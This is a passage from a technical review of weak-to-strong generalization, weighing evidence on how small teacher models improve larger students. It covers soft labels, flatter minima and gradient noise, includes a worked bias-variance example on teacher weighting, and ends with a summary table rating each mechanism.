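Information about which classes are similar cannot explain most of these results. All of Burns and colleagues' text datasets had two classes, so a soft label could show the teacher's confidence but not which wrong answers were plausible. In chess, the student learned from single moves, without probabilities for the alternatives.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes that the teacher's confidence must be well *calibrated*, meaning that predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that their small teachers were usually well calibrated. Even so, training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of all its labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. At those higher accuracies, the harm from discarding most of the examples may have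 outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on many-class image datasets, small teachers improved larger students, but so did an artificial teacher with no information about class similarity. The shuffling experiments described earlier could separate the benefit of that information from a teacher's other benefits, but they used teachers at least as large as their students. It is therefore an open question whether a small teacher's information about similar classes helps a larger student.

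### Flatness and gradient noise

No one seems to have published a measurement of whether students of much smaller teachers reach flatter minima. The closest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who averaged the student's weights over training, a technique others have used to find flat minima, and saw no improvement. They did not measure the curvature of the loss, so their result is weak evidence for or against this mechanism.

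The case for less noisy gradients changes more when the teacher is small. Unlike the perfect teacher in Xie and colleagues' theorem, a poor one also pulls the student towards wrong answers. Suppose the true probability of a positive label is 0.9 for a group of n similar examples, and a teacher trained on other data predicts 0.6. The average of the n true labels has a variance of 0.09/n, and the teacher's squared error is also 0.09. With mixed targets, the expected squared error is

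(1 − ξ)² · 0.09/n + ξ² · 0.09

With n examples, the error is lowest when the teacher's weight is ξ = 1/(n + 1). With four examples the best weight is 0.2, which reduces the error from 0.0225 to 0.018, while pure distillation would raise it to 0.09. With 400 examples the best weight is about 0.0025, and the teacher is almost useless. If a better teacher predicted 0.8, the best weight with four examples would be 0.69.

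In pretraining, Lu and Liu found the same relationship between a teacher's quality and its best weight. For in-domain perplexity, the best weight for their 0.7B teacher was 0.2, the lowest they tried, however much text the teacher had trained on. For an 8.0B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, it was 0.8. This fits the trade-off between noise and bias, but they compared only the finished models and didn't measure the noise in the gradients.

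A student without true labels cannot lower ξ, the weight on its teacher's labels, to give true labels more weight. Faster training would then only make the student reproduce the teacher's mistakes sooner.

### Beating the teacher and beating true labels

In these fine-tuning experiments, students of small teachers never outperformed, on average, the same models trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues' students, for instance, beat their teachers by 3.3 points but scored 3.8 points below models trained on true labels. Elicitation cannot be expected to close that gap, because true labels can elicit the same abilities without the teacher's mistakes.

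In image classification and pretraining, the students that outperformed training on labels alone also had true labels in their loss, so the small teacher supplemented the labels. In pretraining, small teachers often improved the student on other kinds of text but made it worse on the kind it trained on.

Goel and colleagues argue that small teachers could contribute more. A student that was correct whenever either its teacher or the label-trained model was correct would reach 89.2% accuracy, 2.9 points above label training. That is a generous estimate of what the teacher could add, because pooling the correct answers of any two imperfect models raises the total, even if both learned from the same labels.

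The table rates the evidence that each mechanism helps when the teacher is much smaller. Every row except the last concerns how a student outperforms its teacher. The last row covers less noisy gradients, which matter mainly for outperforming a student trained on true labels.

| Mechanism | Condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven shrinkage | The student stops before it fits the teacher's errors | Moderate: early stopping helped, but weight decay and dropout did not |
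| Averaging of label noise | The errors are scattered | Strong for random errors, weak for the errors of real small models |
| Multi-view features from the teacher | The teacher has features that the student lacks | Weak: some students were right where label-trained models were wrong, but chance could explain part of this |
| Elicitation of pretrained features | The student already has the relevant features | Strong: students with frozen features outperformed their teachers |
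| Informative soft labels | The teacher's probabilities are accurate | Weak for confidence, untested for class similarity |
| Flatter minima | The teacher's labels lead to a flatter solution | None: no known measurements |
| Less noisy gradients | The teacher's bias is small, or ξ is low and the loss includes true labels | Indirect: weaker teachers worked best at lower weights |
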